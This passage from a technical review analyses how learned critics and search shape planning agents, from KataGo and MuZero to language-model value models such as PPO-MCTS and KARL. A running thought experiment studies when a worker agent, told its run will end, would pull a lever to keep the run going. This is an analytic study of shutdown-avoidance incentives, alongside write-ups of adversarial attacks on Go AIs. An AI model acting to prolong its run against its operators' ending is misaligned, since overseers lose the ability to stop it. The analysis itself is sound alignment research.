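| 1 million visits | | 82% |
| 10 million visits | | 72% |

The difference probably comes from how far ahead the search must look to find the actual result. KataGo's search, like AlphaZero's, uses that result when it reaches a finished game. After a pass, the game can end on the next move, so a few dozen visits are enough to find the loss. The capture of the ring is much further ahead, and the game continues after it. The search stops at positions that the critic misjudges in the same way, so averaging their values doesn't correct the error. KataGo often predicts a win with over 99% confidence until one move before the capture. Searching with ten million visits can take more than an hour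 per move.

Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside territory that was already safe. The passing attack then lost every game, but the rule sometimes prevents KataGo from passing when it should. In one position they describe, KataGo would pass and win by 8.5 points, while the version with the rule had to place a stone and lost by 25.5.

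Retraining has not solved the ring problem either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: adding ring positions to KataGo's training, alternating nine times between training an attacker and training a defender, and replacing the type of network. Each defence failed against newly trained attackers. A new version of the ring attack won 56% of games against the first defence, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Another version won 42% against the second at the same amount of search. Most of the reliable new attacks still used rings, in altered shapes that a human player could easily handle. A critic can thus learn the correct values for the examples its trainers supply and still misjudge close variants.

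### Does AlphaZero optimise reward or its own evaluator?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, disagree about how to describe these agents. Turner argues that reward shapes a network during training, but that the trained agent need not aim at reward. His main argument concerns policies trained by methods such as PPO. Branwen considers AlphaZero a clear exception because it plans.

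Branwen describes AlphaZero's network as a store of precomputed search results. On this view, the search scores finished games with the true reward, and as the tree grows, true results replace more of the network's guesses. With enough search, the program corrects the network's errors and will sacrifice anything that only accompanied winning in the past. Turner replies that a real search mostly scores positions with a learned evaluator, and that training on reward doesn't guarantee that the evaluator tracks reward everywhere. It might track something that accompanied winning in training, such as capturing pieces. Turner accepts that a system would be optimising reward if most of its decision-making power came from searching on the reward itself.

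As evidence, Branwen points out that game programs using tree search give up territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take risks when they are behind. One would expect this from a search for wins rather than points, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a critic trained only on wins and losses would also rate a safe small lead above a risky large one.

In the worker's choice at the notice, the 1 for working comes from a true ending supplied by the simulator, while the 9 for the lever depends on a learned V. If the critic wrongly returned 1 for ordinary states, a one-step lookahead would score the lever at 0.9 and choose to work. The critic's error would then decide the action, as Turner expects. With one more step of lookahead, the lever would score 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71, and the agent would pull it despite the error, as Branwen expects.

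Each further step of search multiplies the critic's weight by 0.9, so 44 steps reduce it below 1%. Trying both actions at each of those steps would mean searching 2⁴⁴ paths, or about 18 trillion. Selective search needs far fewer paths, but it uses the policy and the critic to choose them. Branwen's argument about unlimited search is therefore correct, but it is little help in predicting how a given agent will behave with limited search.

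Whether KataGo's search relies on true endings or on its critic's estimates depends on the attack. Against the passing attack, 32 visits are enough to reach the true ending and override the network. KataGo usually loses to the ring attack even with ten million visits, because most of them stop at the critic's estimates. We could not predict either result from a general label for the agent. To predict how a planner will treat an option that affects an ending, we need to know which branches reach a correctly modelled ending within its search budget and which stop at the critic's estimate.

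## Tests of whether planning agents respond to changes they were not trained on

The experiments closest to the lever example test planning agents on a changed reward, changed physics or a changed maze. In some, the agent has to learn about the change from experience, and in others it gets a simulator that already includes it. A planner can fail because of its model, its critic or the policy prior that guides its search, so the cause of a failure matters as much as the score.

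### A goal that loses most of its value

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, introduced Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), a test modelled on neuroscience experiments that detect planning in people and animals. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends, and reaching either one ends the run. The test has three phases:

1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent trains from starting points everywhere.
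2. T1 now pays 1. Every run starts in a small zone around T1 that the agent cannot leave, so it sees the new reward and nothing else.
3. The rewards stay the same, and the agent again trains from starting points everywhere.

With γ = 0.97, heading for T1 from a point 12 steps from either goal is initially worth 2.86, and heading for T2 is worth 1.43. After the cut, heading for T1 is worth 0.72. An agent that plans well should therefore go to T2 from the start of the third phase, although it has not revisited most of the environment since the change.

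Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much training the agent needed in the third phase, weighting each training step by the share of test runs that failed to reach T2. On a small grid, an agent that learned a tabular model and recomputed all its values at every step scored a perfect 0. Q-learning, which has no model, scored 39,520. They then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. MuZero's planning helped on this simple task, but its score was still far from the ideal of 0. In its best setting it scored 2,240, against 7,300 for a version of Sarsa with no model.

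MuZero's search could not have reached the new reward. It ran 50 simulations per move, each adding one state to the tree, while the drive to either goal took 80 to 120 steps. From the middle of the environment, the search therefore had to rely on the critic's estimates, which still reflected a reward of 4. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried 100 simulations, which made little difference.

### Three planners, of which one adapted

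Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, turned the test into a pass or fail. An agent passes if it learns to earn close to the best possible return in the first phase and again in the second, where testers start it from points all over the environment. They compared three simple planners that store their models and values in tables:

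| What the model predicts | Which value the planner updates at each step | Adapted? |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | That of a randomly chosen state | Yes |
| One step ahead | That of the current state | No |
| Two steps ahead | That of a randomly chosen state | No |

All three learned about equally well in the first phase. In the second, the planner that updated only its current state corrected its values only inside the zone. In testing it mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. The stale values outside the zone probably led it towards T1 until its one-step lookahead reached the corrected values at the zone's edge, where it turned round, only for the stale values to lead it back. Sarsa did not adapt at all, but it did better because it still walked to T1 and collected 1.

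The two-step model has a different flaw. It takes only the first action as input, so its prediction assumes the agent will choose the second action as it did in training. After a step away from T1, the model tends to predict a step back. It can't represent the consequences of a new policy, even though the environment's dynamics have not changed.

Wan and colleagues also tested two neural-network agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated arm that reaches for one of two targets, and neither adapted. PlaNet searches over action sequences without a critic, so its failure came from its model. Both agents train their models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If old data stays in the buffer, the model learns from a mixture of old and new rewards. Clearing the buffer lets the model learn the new reward but makes it forget the rest of the environment.

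Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, got planning agents to adapt by changing which old samples the replay buffer deletes. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 instead of 1. With a small one, it predicted 1 correctly but forgot the reward at T2. The new buffer deletes the oldest sample only from the neighbourhood of each new sample, using a network that learned early in training which states are close together. With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler planner all adapted. On Mountain Car, it held about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

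Those experiments changed only the rewards. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) also made the zone around T1 slippery, so that actions there failed with probability 0.2. Their agents used separate parts of the model for different regions and retrained only the part for the region that changed. These agents adapted faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer.

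LoCA differs from the lever case because cutting the reward at T1 makes the critic wrong in almost every state, whereas the critic's value of 10 for an ordinary state is still correct after the notice. LoCA also lets the agent train after the change, which a deployed agent with fixed weights cannot do. Failing LoCA therefore doesn't imply that a planner with a correct simulator would miss the lever. LoCA is more relevant to the altered dock, where a familiar action starts to end the run. Even if the robot kept learning, it would overestimate its chance of continuing because its replay buffer would be full of old visits to the dock.

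### What search adds when nothing has changed

A good score on a familiar task is weak evidence that a planner needs its critic when it acts. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes. They tested these versions on eight tasks, including two Atari games, small-board Go and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full agent gets 100%.

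| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for training only) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in testing | 100% |

The agent that scored 90.3% acts directly from its policy during testing, without search, so most of the benefit of search had already passed into the policy's weights. Search during testing still mattered a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Increasing search to 625 simulations per move lowered the median score to 4.7 percentage points below the normal agent's, perhaps because errors in the learned model accumulated.

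### Values of actions the policy rarely takes

Search normally follows the policy prior, so it can miss an unfamiliar option. Hamrick and colleagues tested search without the prior, using breadth-first search, which expands every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a search of five simulations tries each action once and picks the one whose next state has the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy without any search.

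Since the simulator was perfect, the errors had to come from the critic. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that its values are less reliable in states that follow actions the policy rarely takes, because training contains few examples of them. Ordinary tree search largely avoids those states by following the prior.

Considering unused actions lets a planner find useful ones, but it also exposes the planner to the critic's errors. Suppose the worker's planner considers the lever, worth 9, along with ten other unused actions that each leave it stuck in an unfamiliar state with a true value of 0. If the critic's errors in those states are independent and have a standard deviation of 3, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 4.6, and the planner will usually choose the lever. With a standard deviation of 6, the highest estimate will average about 9.2, and the planner will choose a useless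 action about as often as the lever. The lever is a favourable case because it leads back to an ordinary state. If a switch kept the run going but left the agent in an unfamiliar state, the critic's estimate for the switch would also be unreliable.

The critic can overestimate or underestimate. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports persistent overestimation in TD-MPC2, the planner for continuous control that has no term for endings. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that the critic learns the value of following TD-MPC2's policy network, which is weaker than the planner, so the value at the end of the lookahead is for a worse agent than the one acting. *Dream-MPC* (2026) trained TD-MPC2 without planning, then used its critic to score the actions of a much stronger policy. The critic scored them far too low and gave nearly the same value to every run. Planning during training partly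 corrected this, because the planner tried more actions and the critic learned from the results.

### The learned model has the same blind spot

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and play the Atari game Breakout. At sampled states, they listed every sequence of four or eight actions, depending on the task, and compared the total reward that the model predicted with the true total. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors in predicting how well the better policies that the same agents learned later would perform. With such a model, the search may find a better plan but not rate it as better.

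They then removed the critic from the search, replacing its estimates with random play inside the model, and gave every action the same prior. With the learned model, this search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than with the true dynamics. When they restored the learned prior, the search stayed closer to familiar actions, and its predictions were more accurate in a Cart Pole test.

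Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search had perfect dynamics and an unreliable critic, while He and colleagues' free search had no critic and an unreliable model. In both studies, the prior protected the agent by keeping it close to what it had learned in training. Engineers therefore could not fix MuZero's handling of an unfamiliar lever simply by raising its low prior. The search would consider the lever more often, but it would still use a model that was never trained on one.

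### New mazes and an accurate simulator

Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man, and tested whether search helped them on new mazes. With the learned model, search gave very slight gains up to 125 simulations per move, after which performance fell sharply. A perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But performance still levelled off far below what an agent could achieve by training on the new mazes, and eventually fell, so a correct model made up for only some of what the policy and critic had not learned.

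Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, show that a search with correct rules can fail because its critic is outdated. Their agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid with two walls, each with a gap at one end. In training, the first wall's gap is on the left and the second's is on the right. In the hardest test, the gaps swap sides. The planner's simulator contains the new layout, but the network's weights stay fixed. Standard AlphaZero rarely reached the goal in this test, even with a relatively large search budget.

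The critic still assigns a high value to the square in front of the old gap, and bumping into the wall leaves the agent on that square with no penalty except discounting. If that value is 0.7 and γ = 0.95, a plan that bumps into the wall ten times and stops there still scores 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.42. If the critic's value for the start of the detour is 0.3, the search will choose bumping into the wall.

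The remedy prevents the search from returning to a state already on the same path, keeps part of the search tree from one move to the next, and drops the exploration bonus so that the search goes deeper. With all three changes, the agent solved every maze, even on a small budget. Without the ban on repeated states, it scored close to zero on the swapped mazes at every budget tested. The network made the same errors in both cases, so changing the search alone was enough to overcome them.

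Tamassia and Böhmer's search also tries every action from a state once before it goes deeper, whatever the action's prior. With two or four actions, this would reveal the lever almost immediately. It would take a lot of computation in Go, where a player can have hundreds of legal moves.

### Combining old values with a new search

Another approach is to keep the old critic out of the search altogether. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, search an updated simulator using simulated runs instead of a critic, then choose the action with the highest

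αQ₀(s,a) + (1 − α)G(s,a)

Q₀ is the action value learned before the change, G is the average return that the search found, and α lies between 0 and 1. The agent uses only Q₀ when α = 1 and only G when α = 0. It sets α by running short trials in the new simulator, which took about 80 seconds in the tests. Retraining the double DQN (DDQN) that supplied Q₀ took about seven minutes, and retraining AlphaZero took nearly nine hours.

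At the notice, Q₀ is 10 for working and 9 for the lever. If the search finds the correct values, G is 1 for working and 9 for the lever. Working then scores 1 + 9α and the lever scores 9, so the agent pulls the lever if α is below 0.89.

Pettet and colleagues prove that the rule picks the best action if αε + (1 − α)δ is at most half the gap between the two best actions, where ε and δ are the largest errors in Q₀ and G. For the worker, ε is 9, δ is 0 and the gap is 8, so the proof applies for α up to 0.44. They also derive an upper bound on ε from the size of the change, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a change of 0.01 in the transition probabilities gives a bound of 99, even though no value can exceed 100.

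The tests included Cart Pole with stronger gravity or a heavier pole, and Frozen Lake, where the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The Frozen Lake tests changed how often the agent moved in the direction it chose.

| Test | DDQN | Search alone | AlphaZero | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, unchanged | 2,500 | 846 | 2,403 | 2,500 |
| Gravity 50 instead of 9.8 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
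| Gravity 500 | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |
| Pole of 1.2 kg instead of 0.1 kg | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
| Pole of 1.3 kg | 475 | 904 | 1,346 | 904 |
| Frozen Lake, unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chosen direction 43% of the time | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Chosen direction 33% of the time | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

On the slipperiest ice, AlphaZero did no better than the DDQN agent, which doesn't search. A search without learned values did far better than either. Both searches used the new simulator, but AlphaZero's old network still guided its search and scored the states where the search stopped. In Cart Pole, however, AlphaZero performed fairly well under the changes, and it beat the combined rule with the heavier poles.

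The comparison with AlphaZero isn't entirely fair. In Lunar Lander, AlphaZero scored −286 even before the environment changed, while DDQN scored 256, so AlphaZero apparently hadn't learned the task. The combined rule scored the same as DDQN in Lunar Lander, and it matched search alone in Cliff Walking after the environment changed. In those cases, its advantage came from choosing whether to rely on DDQN or search.

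### What each agent had to work with

The studies gave their agents very different information about the change:

| Study | What changed | Information about the change | Further training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Seijen and colleagues; Wan and colleagues; Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues | Reward at one goal | New experience near that goal | Yes |
| Alver and colleagues | Reward, and in one version the dynamics | New experience near that goal | Yes |
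| Hamrick and colleagues, new mazes | Layout | Observations, with or without a correct simulator | No |
| He and colleagues | Nothing, but the search tried unusual actions | None needed | No |
| Pettet and colleagues | Dynamics | Updated simulator | No |
| Tamassia and Böhmer | Layout | Updated simulator | No |

The tests with an updated simulator and fixed weights are the closest to the worker's situation. But throughout training, the agents' actions had affected when their runs ended. A Cart Pole run ends when the pole falls, and a Frozen Lake run ends in a hole or at the goal. These agents' critics could therefore learn which actions lead to the end of a run, which the worker's critic could not.

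The lever test is easier than the maze tests in another respect, because the worker's planner needs only one correct step of lookahead. When the gaps in the mazes swap sides, the critic misjudges a whole region, and the agent has to search through it before finding the goal.

### World-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Newer agents have better world models, but they still struggle when the environment changes and their weights are fixed. In *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), an agent based on DreamerV3 reached its destination in a simulated car like the one it had trained in, but left the road when the car's handling changed. Its world model's prediction errors rose on parts of the route, but DreamerV3 chooses actions with its actor alone, so these errors did not lead to a new plan.

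*Tape* (2026) tests agents in cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule, using rules that did not appear in training. A DreamerV3-style agent succeeded in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 18.7% for a planner that knew the true rule. The model's error for a single step rose only from 0.12 to 0.15 under the new rules, but over 16 predicted steps it grew about fourfold. The planner that knew the true rule also failed in most cases, so the task is hard even without model errors.

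Search with a learned model has worked better in new mazes than it did for MuZero. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained models on 25 maze layouts and tested them on 20 others, with no further training. Planners that used these models outperformed several agents that had learned to reach goals without such planning, and a version that planned on two timescales did best. The result is encouraging for new places, but the new mazes only rearranged the walls and kept the same physical rules, unlike a notice that work will end the run, which changes the rules.

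Policies without planning can fail in new layouts too. *World Action Planner* (2026) tested π0.5, a robot policy from the company that made π∗0.6, with objects moved away from their training positions. When the target was far from its training position, the policy never succeeded and often grasped whatever was near that position.

More recent work on changed dynamics often lets the agent detect the change and retrain. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors the prediction error of a DreamerV3-based agent and discards old experience when the error jumps. This addresses the stale-data problem that Wan and colleagues found in DreamerV2. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a small real car needed about 10,000 steps of further training to adapt to a single change in its dynamics, and about 40,000 to adapt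 from simulation to reality. The paper leaves changes in reward to future work. The review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes the settings tested with continually learning world-model agents as still finite and divided into episodes. These settings either switch between predefined environments or vary the reward while the dynamics stay the same.

Retraining on this scale would come too late for a worker that sees the notice once and has one step to respond. It could help in later runs if the training code recorded how the first run ended.

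## Language models: when a learned scorer takes part in the answer

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and in ordinary use its policy alone chooses the tokens. Most deployed language models therefore resemble the actor-critic agents more than the planners. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, observed that most people who train a language model with PPO deploy only the policy. Often the critic, or value model, is unavailable because nobody saved or released its weights.

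### Training without a critic

Many newer models never had a critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and compares the scores. Every token in answer i receives the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0, its advantage before dividing by σ is 0.75 and theirs is −0.25. A related method, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. In both methods, an amount added to every reward cancels out, as the value of continuing did for the actor-critic worker, but here no network has learned that amount.

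According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, early training on human feedback mostly used PPO, but the open-source community largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, did well without one. Dropping the critic saves memory, simplifies the code and avoids unreliable value estimates. The memory saving is large because the critic is typically a second model the size of the policy (*Unlocking the Critic*, 2026). *S3AC* (2026) lists recent models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi among those trained with critic-free methods, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also reports that PPO-style methods have become less popular. These papers describe published training methods, so they don't reliably show how common critics are in closed models.

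Critics have since come back into partial use, mainly for training agents. GRPO has to wait for the slowest run in each group, and agents' runs vary greatly in length. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SAO, that instead trains on one run per task and uses a critic in place of the group average. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, SAO raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, while an improved GRPO reached 27.0%. SAO also helped to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. But according to *Li2SAO* (2026), the pretrained value model that SAO relies on is closed-source, so the open model doesn't give outsiders a critic to consult.

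It is not settled which approach will prevail. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally led when each update used few attempts. GRPO tended to catch up with larger batches, but it needed more attempts to do so on longer and more complex tasks. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained without a critic on one run per prompt, and training stayed stable for 6,000 updates. When these methods include a critic, it is used to train the policy. A learned score affects a deployed model's reply only if someone adds a scorer to the system that serves the model.

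### Judging a finished answer and predicting an unfinished one

A reward model, R(x,y), takes a prompt x and a finished answer y and estimates how good the answer is. A value model, V(x,y₁…yₜ), takes the prompt and the first t tokens of an answer and estimates the reward the finished answer will earn if a given policy writes the rest. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that in PPO-style training the reward model stays fixed, while the value model keeps learning because the policy keeps changing.

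Process reward models score the individual steps of a solution, and the term covers both kinds of prediction. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways developers obtain the training labels. Some have people or another language model mark each step as right or wrong. Others generate several completions from each step and record how often the completions reach the correct answer, so the scorer they train is a value model.

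| Scorer | What it estimates | Does it value continuing? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Quality of a finished answer | No |
| Process reward model trained on marked steps | Whether a step is correct | No |
| Process reward model trained on completions | Chance that the solution will end up correct | Yes |
| Token-level value model | Expected reward from any point in the answer | Yes |

Suppose the first three steps of a proof are correct but follow an approach that won't work. A model trained on steps marked as correct or incorrect should score this partial proof highly, while a value model should give it a low score.

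### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest way to use a scorer is reranking. The system samples n complete answers and returns the one with the highest score:

y* = argmaxᵢ R(x,yᵢ)

This is also known as best-of-n. When answers are short enough to match exactly, such as numbers, the system can instead hold a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of the samples that agree. Suppose six samples give three different answers:

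| Answer | Scores of its samples | Number of samples | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 0.6, 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

Best-of-n returns 12, the weighted vote returns 15, and a plain majority vote, which needs no scorer, returns 18.

Coding agents can use reranking too. In All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, the agent attempts each problem several times. The system removes attempts that fail its tests and submits the remaining attempt that a learned critic scores highest. It solved 66.4% of the problems with five attempts, compared with 60.6% with one. The developers call the scorer a critic, but the system uses it here to choose among finished attempts, not to decide whether an attempt should continue.

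Selecting finished attempts can still favour those in which the agent kept its run going. Take the worker that is paid only for finishing a job. When the notice appears, one more step of work succeeds with probability 0.3, while an attempt that pulls the lever succeeds with probability 0.73. Suppose the policy pulls the lever in 10% of attempts, and a perfect scorer picks at random among the successful ones. The share of selected attempts that pulled the lever is then

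(0.1 × 0.73)/(0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 21%

Selection doubles the lever's share, even though no component of the system has estimated the value of continuing. Adding more attempts would not raise the share further, because the scorer gives all successful results the same score. The scorer evaluates each attempt only after it has ended, so it determines which result the user gets but cannot change what the agent did.

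### Options that the policy rarely proposes

Like the critics that pick among sampled robot actions, a scorer can't choose an option that is missing from the samples. If the policy produces the option with probability p, the chance that n independent samples include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the most often that reranking can select it, even if the scorer always prefers it.

| Probability of the option | 2 samples | 64 samples | 1,000 samples |
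|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 47% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 6% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 10% |

An agent that can use the option at many steps gets more chances. With two samples per step and p = 0.01, the limit rises from 2% at one step to 63% over 50 steps. The worker has only one step to respond to the notice, so it doesn't benefit from this increase.

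For a language model, p is the probability of a whole sequence of tokens, which can be tiny even if no single token is very unlikely. If an option takes five tokens and each has a probability of 0.1, p is 0.00001, and 64 samples include the option about 0.06% of the time. Using the scorer during generation can avoid this problem. A token with a probability of 0.1 is always among the ten most likely, so a search that considers the top ten at each position would include every token of the option. But the scorer would have to rate the first token highly enough for the search to keep it before the rest of the option had been generated.

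### Searching with PPO's value model

Liu and colleagues used PPO's value model in this way. Their system, PPO-MCTS, runs a tree search like AlphaZero's before writing each token. The policy proposes the 50 most likely next tokens, and the value model scores the partial texts that the search reaches. After 50 simulations, the number of visits to each token determines its chance of being chosen.

This kind of search is easier with text than with a robot. The state is the text so far, so adding a token gives the exact next state without a learned model of the environment.

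A standard search gives an untried branch a value of 0. PPO values can run into the tens, so if the first token tried had a value of 20, the search would hardly ever try another. Liu and colleagues instead start each untried token at the value of the text before it. Tried and untried tokens are then compared from the same baseline, which lets the search explore.

In tests of the method, a model had to continue a negative text in a positive tone, or a positive text in a negative tone. The table shows how often it succeeded.

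| Method | Positive tone wanted | Negative tone wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Best of 50 samples, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Tree search with the value model | 86.7% | 91.1% |

Reranking probably failed because the value model ranked finished texts poorly, not because it lacked good candidates. The policy succeeded in more than half its attempts, so most sets of 50 should have included a success. The search can correct for the value model's errors because it scores finished texts with the actual reward.

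The value model was not enough on its own. In a chatbot test, the policy alone averaged a reward of 1.72, and tree search with the value model raised this to 1.75. A simpler method, which sampled from the policy's top tokens according to the value model's scores without looking further ahead, averaged 0.89. When Liu and colleagues replaced the value model with the reward model in the tree search, the average was 1.70. They had expected the reward model to do worse because it is normally trained only on complete texts. Tree search also slows generation. By their simplest estimate, 50 simulations per token make it 100 times slower, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this.

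The search can also choose the end marker, in which case it scores the finished text with the reward and goes no further. If stopping now would earn 1.2 and the value model predicts 1.5 for continuing, the search favours continuing. A learned value for continuing can thus directly affect the model's behaviour. However, the model could choose the end marker throughout its training, as with the stop command in QT-Opt.

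### Searching through a chain of reasoning

For long reasoning, developers can score larger pieces of text. Wang and colleagues first collected 2.5 million solutions to mathematics problems and used them to train a separate value model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their system then works as follows:

1. The policy starts a number of solutions.
2. It writes two possible continuations of each, up to 4,096 tokens long.
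3. The value model scores all the continuations, and the system keeps the better half.
4. The policy continues from those, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished.
5. A weighted vote chooses the final answer.

They tested this on four sets of competition problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a budget of 256 generations.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 19.4% |
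| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search, then a weighted vote | 45.7% |

Most of the improvement came from sampling many answers, which doesn't require a scorer. The value model added 3.5 points by weighting the votes and another 2.5 by guiding the search.

Search helped less with a 14-billion-parameter policy and 64 generations, averaging 61.0% against 59.6% for a majority vote. On the 2025 AIME exam, one of the four sets, it scored 59.6%, below the majority vote's 67.0%. One reason may be that the value model learned from completions written by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it estimates that model's chance of finishing correctly. A larger model may be able to finish partial solutions that the smaller one can't.

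This value model also learned about a limit that the policy cannot change, the maximum solution length. Wang and colleagues gave any solution that exceeded it a reward of 0, whether or not the solution was going well. In the terms used earlier, they recorded the limit as a termination. The value model can learn to lower its estimate as a rambling solution gets longer, because its input shows the text's length. But if an operator doubled the limit after training, the model's estimates would still assume the old one.

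A critic may be able to judge a solution well without seeing the end of it. *Unlocking the Critic* reports that a critic from PPO training scored truncated solutions about as accurately as complete ones. The solutions were all to a familiar kind of mathematics problem, so the result is little evidence of how well a critic would judge stopping for a new reason.

### The end of a reply and the end of a run

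A chatbot ends its reply by choosing the end marker, but the conversation may continue afterwards. If its critic learned only from rewards for single replies, whatever follows the marker is worth zero by definition, whether the user writes back or the operator switches the model off. A high value for continuing the reply means that the answer is likely to get better or isn't finished yet. It doesn't reflect a preference for staying in service, and the same is true when AlphaZero's critic gives a high value to playing on.

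An agent's run contains many replies. It ends when the agent gives a final answer or when the surrounding software stops it for exceeding a limit. In their coding experiments, Hou and colleagues allowed up to 300 turns and 128,000 tokens. A value model for an agent estimates the chance that the whole run succeeds, which depends on both kinds of ending. During training the agent chooses when to answer but normally cannot raise the limits, so the value of a partly finished run is learned in much the same way as for the cleaning robot, whose runs all stopped at step 500.

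### Agents that score each step before taking it

*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent from Databricks that uses such a value model when it acts. The agent answers difficult questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. Its developers trained the policy without a critic network, using the results of groups of attempts. They then trained a separate 4-billion-parameter value model to predict, from any point in a run, the chance that the final answer will be correct.

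At each step, the policy writes two candidates, and the agent uses the one that the value model scores higher. The candidates can be search queries, summaries of earlier work or final answers. The system does this in several parallel runs and combines their answers in a weighted vote. It scored 70.4 on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that require many searches, compared with 57.0 for the policy alone. The weighted vote did better than both a plain vote and taking the answer from the highest-scoring run.

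A final answer can be one of the candidates, so the value model's scores can determine whether the run continues. Suppose one candidate is to answer now, with a 55% chance of being right, and the other is to search again, which leads to a correct answer 70% of the time. If the value model estimates these chances accurately, the agent will search again. As with the end marker, the agent controlled this ending in training.

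At the notice, the value model would have to score something new. The worker that is paid for finishing a job had a value of 0.81 in an ordinary state. Suppose a KARL-style agent is in the same position, and its two candidates are to keep working and to pull the lever:

| Candidate | Score if the value model ignores the notice | Score if it takes the notice into account |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 0.81 | 0.30 |
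| Pull the lever | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The agent pulls the lever only if the notice lowers the first score by more than 0.08 without lowering the second as much. The value model scores each candidate before the environment responds, so its output works like a Q-value. The model has no simulator to show that the run has ended, and it can make the same mistake as the greedy Q agent.

KARL's value model has one advantage over an Atari network, because the notice is text and the model started out as a language model trained on a lot of writing about deadlines and extensions. It might use what it learned there in its prediction. But success at predicting which document searches lead to correct answers is weak evidence that it would, since that task doesn't require knowledge of deadlines or extensions.

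The proposal limit applies as well. If the policy suggests pulling the lever 10% of the time, a pair of candidates includes it only 19% of the time. Sampling more candidates would raise that share, but adding a second value model trained on the same runs would not.

### AlphaProof: a value that counts the steps left

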